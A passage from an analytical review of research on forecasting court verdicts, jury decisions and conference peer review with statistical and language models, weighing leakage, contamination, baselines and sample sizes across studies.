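In 2018 and 2019, replacing the judgment's facts with the earlier summary removed more than two-thirds of the models' skill. Text length does not explain the difference, since the facts sections were only slightly longer, and when Medvedeva and colleagues cut them to match the summaries, the simplest model did about as well as before. The two more advanced models clearly outperformed the simplest one on the judgments but had no advantage on the summaries. Their advantage seems to have come mostly from recognising how the Court writes up each kind of case.

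Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. The summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the government's reply, which a lawyer in the case could read before the verdict. A forecaster with both sides' submissions might therefore do better than the models that used the summaries.

In the 2020 results, the models that read the judgments recognised at least 90% of the non-violations but fewer than half of the violations, and the researchers could not find out why. Whichever text they used, none of the models did better that year than always predicting "violation". This may be partly because they trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so they could not learn that violations were more common.

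*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system that had done somewhat better, a website that retrains its model every month and predicts that month's verdicts from the earlier summaries. The paper reports 75% accuracy but no baseline. At the violation rates in the table, 75% would be a skill score between 0.24 and 0.41.

Language models also predict verdicts more accurately when they read the judge's version of the facts. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well six models could predict whether Chinese courts had fully granted, partly granted or rejected each claim in 657 civil cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 55.8% of the time when it read the facts as the judge found them, and 50.7% when it read only the evidence the two sides had submitted. Always choosing the most common outcome would have given 39% accuracy, so the skill scores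 are 0.28 and 0.20. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Liu and colleagues took the descriptions of the evidence from the judgments.

### Verdicts in the training data

A language model's training data may include the verdict it is asked to predict, either in the judgment itself or in news reports, legal commentary and later rulings that cite it. Researchers call this contamination. Removing every trace of the verdict from the input does not solve the problem, because the parties' names can be enough for the model to recall the result, even when the input is a summary written years before the verdict.

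*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) illustrates the problem of leaked outcomes with programming puzzles. The training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 originally ended in September 2021. In one informal test, the model solved all ten easy puzzles from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised answers. But steady accuracy on both sides of the cutoff does not prove that a model is free of contamination, since developers may have trained it on later material without saying so.

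A model cannot always reproduce a verdict that was in its training data. The risk that it is repeating a verdict rather than predicting it is greatest for famous cases, which people discuss most and which researchers and journalists like to use as tests.

### What counts as predicting a court

Medvedeva and McBride counted 12 papers (7%) as actually forecasting verdicts, and they required the test data in each to have existed before the judgment. A model could still learn from old judgments, as long as the researchers tested it on information a user could have had beforehand. Medvedeva and McBride also excluded a system that asked users legal questions about the case, because only a judge could answer them with authority. They left three more papers undecided because the data were private and nobody could check when they had become available.

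The 12 papers that qualified reported results between 56% and 79%. Of the others, one reported 98% for the Strasbourg court and another 99% for French courts. These figures come from different courts with different baselines, so the gap between them measures leakage less well than the comparison on identical cases. But the survey shows how common the problem is and why it persists. Several of the field's standard datasets consist of facts taken from judgments, and researchers compete for the highest score on them, so a genuine forecast with 65% accuracy looks like a failure beside a result of 98%.

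### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They scored its predictions on 22 cases. The Court had found a violation in 17 of them, so always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time.

The researchers tried three prompts. In the first, they asked the model only for an assessment and a prediction. In the second, they added a four-step test written by a legal expert: whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether national law allowed the interference, whether it served a legitimate aim such as public safety, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. In the third, they had the model write its own version of the test from the Court's official guide. Three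 senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the Court's and rated how fully it covered each step.

The expert's test produced the highest-rated reasoning, averaging 4.45 out of 5, against 4.22 for the guide and 3.95 for the simple prompt. But the simple prompt gave the most accurate predictions, with 18 of 22 correct (82%). The other two and the blind rule each got 17. Across all the rated answers, the model's reasoning was rated about as highly when its prediction was wrong (4.20) as when it was right (4.27).

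One likely reason is that the ratings measured how complete the reasoning was. With the simple prompt, the model already covered nearly all the steps, and the expert's test mainly stopped it from skipping the question of whether national law allowed the interference. Many cases depend on the last step, where the judges weigh the state's reasons against the applicant's rights. A model can write about that step at length and still weigh them differently from the Court.

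In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, for example, a Turkish prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had sent him, which he said contained physiotherapy exercises and course material. The Court found the restriction proportionate because it accepted that printouts could carry hidden messages and that checking large numbers of them would overburden the staff. The model missed this practical point. Under the expert's test, its answer also cast doubt on whether the restriction was lawful, although the two sides agreed that it had a legal basis. The model was never given the submissions that recorded this agreement, so better reasoning would not have revealed it.

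The expert's prompt may also have contained a mistake. Its last rule, as printed in the paper's appendix, is to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not, which is backwards. If the model received that wording, it would have given the wrong answer whenever it analyzed the case correctly and followed the rule.

A sample of 22 cases is too small to settle whether GPT-5.4 predicts this court's verdicts better than the blind rule does. With 18 correct answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 95%, though it is very unlikely to be near 98%. It would take roughly 500 cases to show reliably that a model with a true accuracy of 82% beats the blind rule's 77%. The model could improve on the blind rule only in the five cases that were non-violations. The students' ratings of the reasoning were mostly close together near the top of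 the scale, so a moderate link between reasoning and accuracy could have gone undetected.

The test was also easier than a real forecast in some ways. The facts came from the judgments, and the prompt listed the earlier cases that the Court had cited in its reasoning. The model's training data ran to the end of August 2025 and the cases dated from April 2025 onwards, so about half of the verdicts could have been in it. Raina and colleagues expected little memorisation of cases this recent and little discussed, though their early experiments had shown that models had memorised well-known ones. These advantages would tend to raise the model's accuracy, but it still got at most one more case right than the baseline.

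### Conditions for a fair test

Medvedeva and McBride argue that a test should start from who will use the forecast and when. Someone deciding whether to complain to Strasbourg has only their own account and the rulings of the national courts, often in another language. Once the Court has published its summary of the case, they can use it to decide whether to settle.

The baseline also depends on the stage a case has reached. In 2015, according to Aletras and colleagues, the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Predicting failure for every new application would nearly always be right, whereas "violation" is the better guess for cases that reach judgment. A fair test therefore has to include the kinds of case its users will bring and report the baseline for them.

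The input must consist of documents that already existed at the point the prediction is meant to be made, in their original wording. The model's training must have ended before the verdicts, and it must have no internet access, so that it can't look them up. Testing the model on later cases than those it was trained on also shows whether it still predicts accurately after the law changes, which a random split of old cases doesn't show. There must be enough cases, including enough with the less common outcome, to distinguish the model's performance from that of a rule that always predicts the more common one.

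Recording forecasts before the verdicts, as The Economist does with SCOTUSbot, rules out both kinds of leak, but a model may be out of date by the time the results arrive. Raina and colleagues faced a similar trade-off, because testing an older model would have reduced the risk of contamination but revealed little about current models. At Strasbourg the wait can be short, because many of the cases due for judgment in the next few months are ones that the Court summarised years ago.

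## Ordinary courts and administrative boards

Most legal decisions are far more routine than those of the Supreme Court or the Strasbourg court. They concern matters such as unpaid bills, back injuries at work, and where a child will live after the parents separate. A single judge or official often makes them, so many are not panel verdicts. They are still a useful comparison for panels because they show how well a model can predict one decision-maker, and there are enough of them to measure accuracy precisely.

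### Civil lawsuits, filing by filing

The largest of these tests covers 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 US states. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) followed each case through its documents and made a new forecast at each of the 835,190 documents. The possible outcomes were a win or a loss for the plaintiff (the side that sued), or a settlement (an agreement between the two sides to end the case). Settlements are not verdicts, but a realistic test has to include them because nobody can know at the start which cases will settle.

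Each forecast used only the record up to that point in the case. Lera and colleagues removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after its date. They trained the model on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the rest, about 20,000 cases with 140,000 documents.

The method imitates how experienced lawyers recall similar cases and their outcomes. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about each document and writes a short summary. A smaller model then converts the summary and the full text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when two documents describe similar facts or arguments. Lera and colleagues combine the embeddings of all the filings so far to represent the current state of the case. They then search the cases that ended before this one began for the 10, 50 and 1,000 closest matches, and record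 how often the plaintiff won.

Suppose a customer sues a shop after a fall, and plaintiffs won 35 of the 50 most similar earlier cases. The model receives that 70% win rate as one of 98 inputs. The other inputs include the area of law, the types of party, the status of any motion to dismiss, and the past results of the judge and the law firms. A set of decision trees turns these inputs into a probability for each outcome.

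The model's most probable outcome was correct for 61% of documents. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been right for 45%, so the skill score is 0.29. The five most influential inputs were win rates in similar cases, but a simpler model without the similar cases, the text or the records of judges and law firms still got 58% right. Basic facts, such as who is suing whom and over what, seem to provide much of the same information as the similar cases.

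The model was much more reliable when it was confident. It was right 97% of the time when it gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, and 95% of the time when it gave a loss a probability above 90%. These forecasts cover only about one document in twenty, or some 7,000 documents, and accuracy on the rest works out at about 59%. Although many of the 7,000 documents belong to the same cases, they are much stronger evidence than the roughly 14 cases behind the similar result for Stiglitz's Supreme Court model.

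Injury claims and other torts were the easiest to predict, and state courts were easier than federal ones. Business, property and intellectual property disputes were the hardest, as were cases with a company on either side. Accuracy fell to 54% when Lera and colleagues trained the model on some states and tested it on others.

Some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Many settlements are private and appear in the court record only as dismissals, which Lera and colleagues count as losses for the plaintiff. Settlements make up 34% of their cases, while an earlier study of two federal districts estimated about two-thirds. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be correct forecasts of private settlements, and some of the losses it appears to forecast correctly may actually have been settlements.

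### Why forecasts do not become more certain

A case file grows as the sides answer each other and the judge rules on their motions, so one might expect the forecasts to become more certain. To test this, Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome a 100% chance and about 1.10 when it gives each a one-third chance. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80.

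Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest because the mix of cases changed. Predictable cases tend to end early, for example when a judge dismisses a weak claim or a defendant never responds, so the late documents come mostly from cases that were hard to predict from the start. Among cases of the same final length, average entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

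That explains why uncertainty rose, but not why it did not fall within each case. New information should make a well-calibrated forecaster more certain on average, so the later filings must have contained little that the model could use. Lera and colleagues suggest that the filings in a difficult case seldom settle the questions that make it difficult. The outcome of such a case may depend on how a witness performs at trial, or on evidence that the two sides exchanged but never filed. The method could also be partly responsible, because it combines all the filings so far into one representation, which a single decisive document may hardly change.

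Better information helped with the easy cases. Lera and colleagues sorted the documents into 15 groups by entropy and compared the full model with the simpler one on cases where they disagreed. In the most predictable group, the full model was right in 90% of the disagreements and the simpler one in 2%. In the least predictable groups, the models were right about equally often. This could mean that the law doesn't settle the hardest cases, or that the decisive facts are missing from the record. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so its 61% accuracy is not an estimate of the noise ceiling.

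### Workers' compensation hearings

In North Carolina, injured workers whose employers dispute their claims can go to the state's Industrial Commission. A deputy commissioner holds a hearing and decides the case, and the full Commission hears appeals. *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models* (Manathunga and Doan, 2026) tested whether eight general language models could tell who had won from text in the deputy commissioners' decisions, with names and dates removed. The models worked zero-shot, meaning they saw no examples of past cases and had no special training.

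In one test the models received only the issues the hearing had to resolve, and in the other the findings of fact. The table compares the results with a rule that always predicts a win for the worker.

| Input | Cases | Always "worker wins" | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 6,103 | 63.3% | 51.0% (skill −0.33) | 55.5% (skill −0.21) |
| Findings of fact | 14,225 | 64.5% | 83.7% (skill 0.54) | 87.1% (skill 0.64) |

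Only the issues are available before the decision. The findings of fact are part of it, so the 84% has the same weakness as the high scores on Strasbourg judgments. Manathunga and Doan assume that both sides could know the findings beforehand, but neither could know whose account the deputy commissioner would believe.

The gap comes partly from leakage and partly from how little information the issues contain. After Manathunga and Doan removed common words, the lists of issues averaged 49 words and the findings averaged 758. A forecaster learns almost nothing about the evidence from an issue such as whether the worker is entitled to compensation. A fair forecast would use the medical records and the testimony from the hearing, which Manathunga and Doan did not test separately. Its accuracy would probably fall between the two results.

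The models did worse than the blind rule on the issues because they predicted too many losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly predicted 98% of the workers' losses but only about 4% of their wins, since it answered "lost" nearly every time. The wording of the prompt could reverse this tendency. With the standard prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 53% of a smaller test set right. With another prompt, which included the statement "The plaintiff won the case" and an irrelevant remark about Middle English grammar, it predicted a win almost every time and got 63% right, about the same as the blind rule.

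Manathunga and Doan trained older kinds of text classifier on past decisions, from which the classifiers learned how often workers win. The best one got 69% right from the issues alone, a skill score of 0.16. The eight language models are well behind today's. A current model might estimate the win rate better, but a list of issues would still contain no evidence.

### How much it helps to know the judge

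French law gives judges wide discretion over where a child will live after a separation. It lists factors they may consider, such as the child's wishes and any violence between the parents, but gives no rule for weighing them. The judge's identity is therefore more likely to affect these rulings than most others. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested whether it does on 18,937 appeal court rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. The child went to live with the mother in 67% of them, with the father in 22%, and alternated between the two in 10%. Because France bans the profiling of judges by name, Zambrano gave them pseudonyms.

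For each of 13 presiding judges, Zambrano trained one model on that judge's rulings and a pooled model on the rulings of all the other judges. Both models predicted that judge's cases, and Zambrano ran this comparison with three standard algorithms. The judge's own model did better for all 13 judges with one algorithm, and for nine of the 13 with each of the other two. Its average lead was three to six points on the macro F1 score, a 100-point scale that gives the three outcomes equal weight. The pooled model averaged 77 to 79 points. The judge's own model had this lead even though it was trained on only a few hundred rulings and the pooled model on thousands.

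The study's most striking figures are weaker evidence. Zambrano contrasts a top score of 92.85 for one judge's model with 82.63 for the pooled model, but the two scores come from different test sets, and the first is based on only 63 rulings. In a second run with a slightly different mix of training data, that judge's model scored 86.5 on the same 63 rulings and the pooled model scored 88.6. A model trained on the rulings of a judge in Besançon scored 92 on those of a judge on the island of Réunion, whose own model scored only 85. With test sets this small, a few rulings can change which model scores higher.

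The average lead is harder to dismiss, but it may not all come from the judge. Most of the 13 judges sat in one city, so their models could have learned the habits of a local court or the circumstances of local families. Each judge's test set is almost exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano split the data by child and not by family. If so, a judge's own model may have trained on rulings about siblings of children in the test set, an advantage the pooled model would not have had. Both models also used facts that a language model had extracted from the rulings, including whether each parent was fit, so some of their accuracy probably comes from leakage.

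Lera and colleagues found that the records of judges and law firms added little once the model had information about the case and how similar ones had ended. The two results are compatible because the US data cover many areas of law where judges have less discretion, and many of those cases end without a ruling.

Zambrano cites a 2020 experiment on judicial panels in which Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling gave a model only the surnames of the Strasbourg judges in each case. It correctly predicted 65% of the outcomes, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge elected for the accused state normally sits on the case, so the surnames also reveal the country, and some countries lose far more often than others. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges' personal views decided the cases.

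### The average judge and one particular judge

When judges disagree about the same case, a model can come close to their average without being able to predict any one judge's decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and all the models were closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were.

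Suppose three judges would give the same offender four, six and eleven years. Their average is seven. A model that always answers "seven" matches the average perfectly, while the judges miss it by three years, one year and four years. But as a forecast of the sentence that the offender will actually receive, seven is wrong whichever judge hears the case. For a judge drawn at random, the expected error has two parts:

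expected squared error = (model's sentence − judges' average)² + variance of the judges' sentences

A model that matches the average better reduces only the first part. Reducing the second requires knowing which judge will hear the case and how that judge differs from the others. Zambrano's separate models are meant to capture these differences.

Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence in either case, but suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. Being close to the judges' average doesn't show this. If the right sentence in the example were ten years, the judge who gave eleven would be closer to it than the model. Matching the average could be more useful for predicting a panel's decision, because its members may compromise on a sentence near the middle of their views, but comparing the model with individual judges doesn't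 test this.

A related pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real cases and found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed and were about as severe. Some correlation is to be expected, because serious crimes bring longer sentences than minor ones. Predicting the differences between sentences for similar crimes is harder.

Even a model that gives typical sentences may respond to different features of a case than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had tested on 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision less consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. A forecast of the judges' decisions based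 on GPT-4o's own rulings would have missed the effect of sympathy.

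## Juries

Knowing which judge would decide improved Zambrano's forecasts of French custody rulings by a few points, but someone forecasting a jury's verdict has to work from the case and from what people in the area are generally like. Courts draw jurors by lot, and the jurors have no record of earlier votes. Lawyers can question the candidates and remove some of them, but little is known about those who remain. Juries deliberate in private and usually give no reasons for their verdicts.

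Researchers usually can't watch juries deliberate. According to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the field, the taping of several federal juries in 1955 caused a protest that led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Most of the evidence since then comes from questionnaires, interviews with former jurors, and mock juries, in which volunteers judge an invented or simplified case.

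### How often judge and jury agree

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 US judges in the 1950s how they would have decided the criminal trials that juries were deciding in their courtrooms. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison in four places and got similar results. Both studies count a hung jury, one that cannot reach a verdict, as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

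| | 1950s (3,576 trials) | 2000–2001 (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Agreement | 78% | 75% |
| Always "guilty" | 67% | 68% |
| Skill of the judge's view as a forecast | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The judge hears the same witnesses as the jury and sometimes knows facts that the jury doesn't. Yet predicting that the jury will agree with the judge produces only a third fewer errors than the baseline in the older study, and the reduction is smaller in the newer one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the judges said what they would have decided and did not try to forecast the jury. But adjusting for juries being more lenient would not have improved a yes-or-no forecast. In the 1950s trials, juries convicted 77% of the defendants whom the judge would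 have convicted and acquitted 82% of those whom the judge would have acquitted, so the judge's view was the best guess in both cases.

Knowing the strength of the evidence would have improved the predicted probabilities. In a study by Eisenberg and colleagues, leaving out hung juries, the jury convicted in 87% of the trials in which the judge rated the prosecution's evidence as strong, 61% of those with medium evidence and 46% of those with weak evidence. They conclude that juries respond to evidence much as judges do but need more of it to convict.

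The rate of agreement was 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona, but 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington, DC. In the Bronx, the judge's view matched the verdict in only two more of the 68 trials than a constant prediction of "guilty" would have. Some of the variation between places may come from the mix of cases, since lawyers who know that local juries tend to acquit will settle different cases before trial. Kalven and Zeisel also thought that jurors are freer to follow their own values when the evidence is close. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) revisits this idea. If Kalven and Zeisel were right, forecasting a close case requires knowing the community as well as the evidence.

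Civil juries look about as predictable by this measure. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, and that juries were no more likely than judges to favour plaintiffs.

Judge-jury agreement is useful as the score of a very well-informed human, which a language model would have to match. None of these figures is a noise ceiling, because a judge and a jury can disagree for consistent reasons that a forecaster could learn. Estimating the ceiling would require two juries to decide the same trial, which courts don't arrange.

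### The first ballot

Jurors usually vote early in their deliberations, and the side with the majority on that first ballot eventually wins in about 90% of cases, according to three older studies cited in *Jury Research in America*, including Kalven and Zeisel's. Anyone who could see the first ballot would therefore forecast better than the judge. Nobody outside the room can see it in time, and researchers studying real juries have to rely on what jurors remember afterwards. But the finding means a forecaster can ignore most of the deliberation and just estimate how ordinary people will lean once they have heard the evidence.

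Even a perfect estimate of how the eligible population leans would leave a lot to chance, because the court draws only 12 people. Suppose 60% of the population would lean towards "guilty". A random jury of 12 will start with a majority for "guilty" about 67% of the time, a majority for "not guilty" about 16% of the time, and an even split the rest of the time. If the initial majority wins 90% of the time and even splits go either way equally often, the verdict will be "guilty" about 70% of the time, so the best possible forecast will be wrong about 30% of the time. If 80% of the population leans towards "guilty", the best forecast will be wrong about 11% of the time.

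This calculation leaves out hung juries, which made up 5.5% of Kalven and Zeisel's trials and 8.8% of the newer ones. It also treats a 7–5 majority as no weaker than an 11–1 majority, which is surely wrong. But it shows that a model would need to accurately predict the share of people on each side of the question, not just the average opinion.

### Language models as mock jurors

Lawyers already test their arguments on mock juries, and *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) suggests that people with less money could use language models as a rough substitute. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with human mock jurors. It reran an earlier experiment about an alleged sexual assault, using the same eight-page trial transcript in 24 versions that varied the defendant's race and status, the number of accusers and the delay before the report.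 OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2,304 responses in all. The human jurors were 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*

The models voted "guilty" 21% of the time and the students 49%, even though the models' average rating of the probability of guilt was slightly higher, at about 64% against 59%. This is probably because the students' ratings varied more. Their standard deviations were 22 to 32 points, depending on the version, while the models' ranged from 2.7 for Claude to 11.8 for o1. When ratings vary as widely as the students' did, many are high enough to justify a conviction, but few are when nearly all of them are close to 64%.

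Combining individual votes into a jury makes the gap larger. If each juror has a 49% chance of favouring "guilty", a jury of 12 starts with a majority for conviction about 36% of the time. If the chance is 21%, it does so about 0.5% of the time. The 49% and 21% figures are averages over all the versions, and the models' votes depended heavily on the version. With five accusers, nearly 40% of their votes were guilty, compared with less than 5% with one accuser, and the odds of a guilty vote were 18 times as high.

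Like the students, the models were harsher on White defendants and on those with several accusers. But the models were also more likely to convict when the accuser had reported the assault sooner, which made little difference to the students. A lawyer who used these models to judge how much a delay in reporting mattered would have overestimated its effect.

### Describing the juror to the model

An obvious remedy for the narrow spread is to tell the model whom to imitate. Harrington and Stillwell, who also tested chatbots on the Supreme Court's 2025 term, tried this in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (2026) with about 1,200 people eligible for jury service. Each person read one of four versions of an accomplice's confession and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely it made them to find the defendant guilty. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then answered the same question once for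 each person, given that person's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education.

GPT-4.1 missed the person's actual rating by an average of 2.52 points, Gemini by 2.93 and Claude by 3.36. People differed from the human average by 2.03 points. Harrington and Stillwell treat that figure as a measure of human consistency, but it is also the error from predicting the average human rating for everyone. All three models did worse than this simple rule, although nobody could apply it without surveying people first.

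The group's opinion matters more than each person's when forecasting a jury. GPT-4.1's average rating was almost exactly right, but its errors on different versions of the confession may have cancelled out. Claude's ratings were 2.34 points too low overall. In the two versions that referred to the defendant only as "the other person" or left a blank, Claude's average rating was below 2 at every level of education, while the human averages were around 6.

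The descriptions did not produce realistic variety either. When the confession named the defendant, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 Black jurors, all 33 with only a high school diploma and all 64 who earned between $50,000 and $75,000. Harrington and Stillwell see this as stereotyping, but the groups have little in common, so a simpler explanation is that the model answered 9 for almost everyone. They also report in one passage that Gemini greatly exaggerated the gap between Republicans and Democrats, but another passage and the table of errors imply that it did not.

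When earlier versions of these models invented their own jurors, they did worse. One juror was a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, and another was Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. Supplying census data made the panels look more plausible.

Harrington and Stillwell then fine-tuned a small open model on their survey and report that its ratings were much closer to the human ones. They did not test it on separate data, so the improvement may only reflect memorised answers. They also trained it on the average or most common response to each question, which would teach it the typical answer but not how much people's answers varied.

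More detailed descriptions can have a large effect. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, played 12 jurors whose political views ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They judged 500 invented criminal cases, each with two alternative defendants, with and without a statement from the defendant. Across the models, conservative jurors chose more serious charges than liberal ones, and jurors tended to respond better to a statement from a defendant whose background suited their politics. The statement left the verdict unchanged in roughly 70% to 85% of decisions, and it made the average outcome harsher for 15 of the 20 models.

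Wu points out that research on human jurors has found similar patterns. That makes the results plausible, but no people judged these 500 cases, so nobody knows whether the effects would be the same size in human jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote both the cases and the jurors, and it may have made the political cues clearer than they would be in real cases. On average, 64.5% of the decisions in a case favored the same outcome, and only three cases were unanimous. Some of the disagreement comes from pooling 20 different models, and it may not resemble the disagreement among 12 people from one county.

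Commercial products may not have solved these problems. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* quotes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno, who compared AI mock jurors on two cases. They found that the AI jurors' predictions differed widely from human decisions, from one another and within the same model. The article's author is a jury consultant whose business competes with these products.

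### Simulated deliberation

In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had simulated jurors argue with each other. The experiment recreates the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other 11 to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve copies of a model each played one juror, and the jury voted after every 12 turns. Ersoz ran the experiment nine times with GPT-4o and nine times with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Of the 18 runs, 17 ended in a hung jury and one in an acquittal.

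In real trials, fewer than one jury in ten hangs. Ersoz measures the models against the film, but the film shows an outcome that real juries very seldom reach. Given the first-ballot finding, we would expect the runs that began 11–1 for conviction to end in conviction, but none did. The models went wrong by making the lone dissenter as stubborn as the other jurors.

The set-up encouraged this, because each character came with biases and arguments to make, and in two-thirds of the runs with an initial vote as well. A run also ended as a hung jury after three votes in a row without a change, whereas a judge can tell a real jury to keep deliberating. An instruction to keep an open mind raised the average number of vote changes per run from two to six for Llama and made no difference for GPT-4o. Ersoz attributes the contrast to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ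 in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that. Simulating deliberation may add more error to a forecast than it removes. Counting the simulated jurors' first votes is simpler and fits the evidence on real juries better.

### Forecasting real trials

Predicting mock jurors' answers is easier than predicting the verdict in a real trial. Everyone in a mock-juror study reads the same short text and usually gives an individual opinion. A real jury spends days or weeks watching witnesses, then has to agree on answers to the questions the judge puts to it.

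In spring 2026 a California jury heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had betrayed the company's founding mission as a nonprofit. Before the jury deliberated, Softcoded's newsletter post *All Rise, Part 2* reported an informal experiment in which five models acted as jurors on the trial materials. Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok found for Altman overall, while Trinity-mini, a much smaller model, found for Musk with high confidence. Telling the models who had made them produced no clear favouritism. Grok, built by Musk's company, was harsher on him when told this.

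The nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's case in less than two hours, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once. The four large models had correctly predicted that OpenAI would win, but for a different reason. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and so, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026), never reached the merits. The models' reasoning, as Softcoded describes it, was mostly about the merits, especially whether OpenAI had ever made an enforceable promise. Claude even found for Musk on unjust enrichment, one of the claims that, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the court dismissed as untimely. This is only one trial, and because the four models read the same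 materials and reasoned alike, their predictions amount to little more than one forecast.

No systematic test of language models on real jury trials appears to exist. The materials are hard to get before the verdict, since few trials have a public daily transcript and the jurors' backgrounds are mostly private. Using published opinions on old cases reintroduces leakage, and in the US these opinions also over-represent convictions, because the prosecution generally can't appeal an acquittal. Most disputes end in a plea or a settlement, so the cases that reach a jury are unrepresentative.

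These obstacles are practical, and the 2000–2001 study overcame some of them. Courts in four places asked judges to complete a questionnaire before the verdict, and 382 trials produced usable data. A similar study could give a model the transcript and the judge's instructions while the jury deliberated, and record its forecast beside the judge's. If the model's true accuracy were 78%, the rate at which Kalven and Zeisel's judges agreed with juries, about 130 trials would usually be enough to show that it did better than a rule that is right 67% of the time.

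## Conference peer review

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have twice had two panels decide the same submissions, which courts don't do with juries. Scientific papers also suit prediction because they contain most of what the committee is supposed to judge.

### From submission to decision

Most studies of peer review use data from ICLR, which publishes even rejected papers, along with their reviews, scores and decisions. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

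*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) follows 11,672 papers through the 2025 conference. Reviewers had about three weeks to write their reports and give each paper a score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 means just below the bar for acceptance and 6 just above it. Submitting authors then had about two weeks to reply and revise their papers before the area chairs weighed the results. ICLR accepted about 32% of the papers.

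The authors' replies, called rebuttals, can change the result. Reviewers raised 23% of their scores during this stage and lowered 1%. ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average score rose, but only 8% of those whose average stayed the same. After the rebuttals, nearly a fifth of the papers that had ranked in the top 30% were no longer in it. The authors' arguments don't explain all of these changes, since the other reviewers' scores were among the best predictors of whether a reviewer would change a score, and disagreement between reviewers shrank by about a tenth.

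### The same papers before two committees

In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions, 882 papers, to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of the papers, or 23%. Both accepted 99 and both rejected 580. On average, each committee accepted about 23% of the papers and rejected 50.6% of those the other accepted. When NeurIPS first ran the experiment, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026), and again one committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

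That is better than chance, since committees that picked 23% of the papers at random would have rejected 77% of each other's choices and disagreed on 35% of all the papers. The real committees agreed far more about which papers to reject than about which to accept. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 15% of the time.

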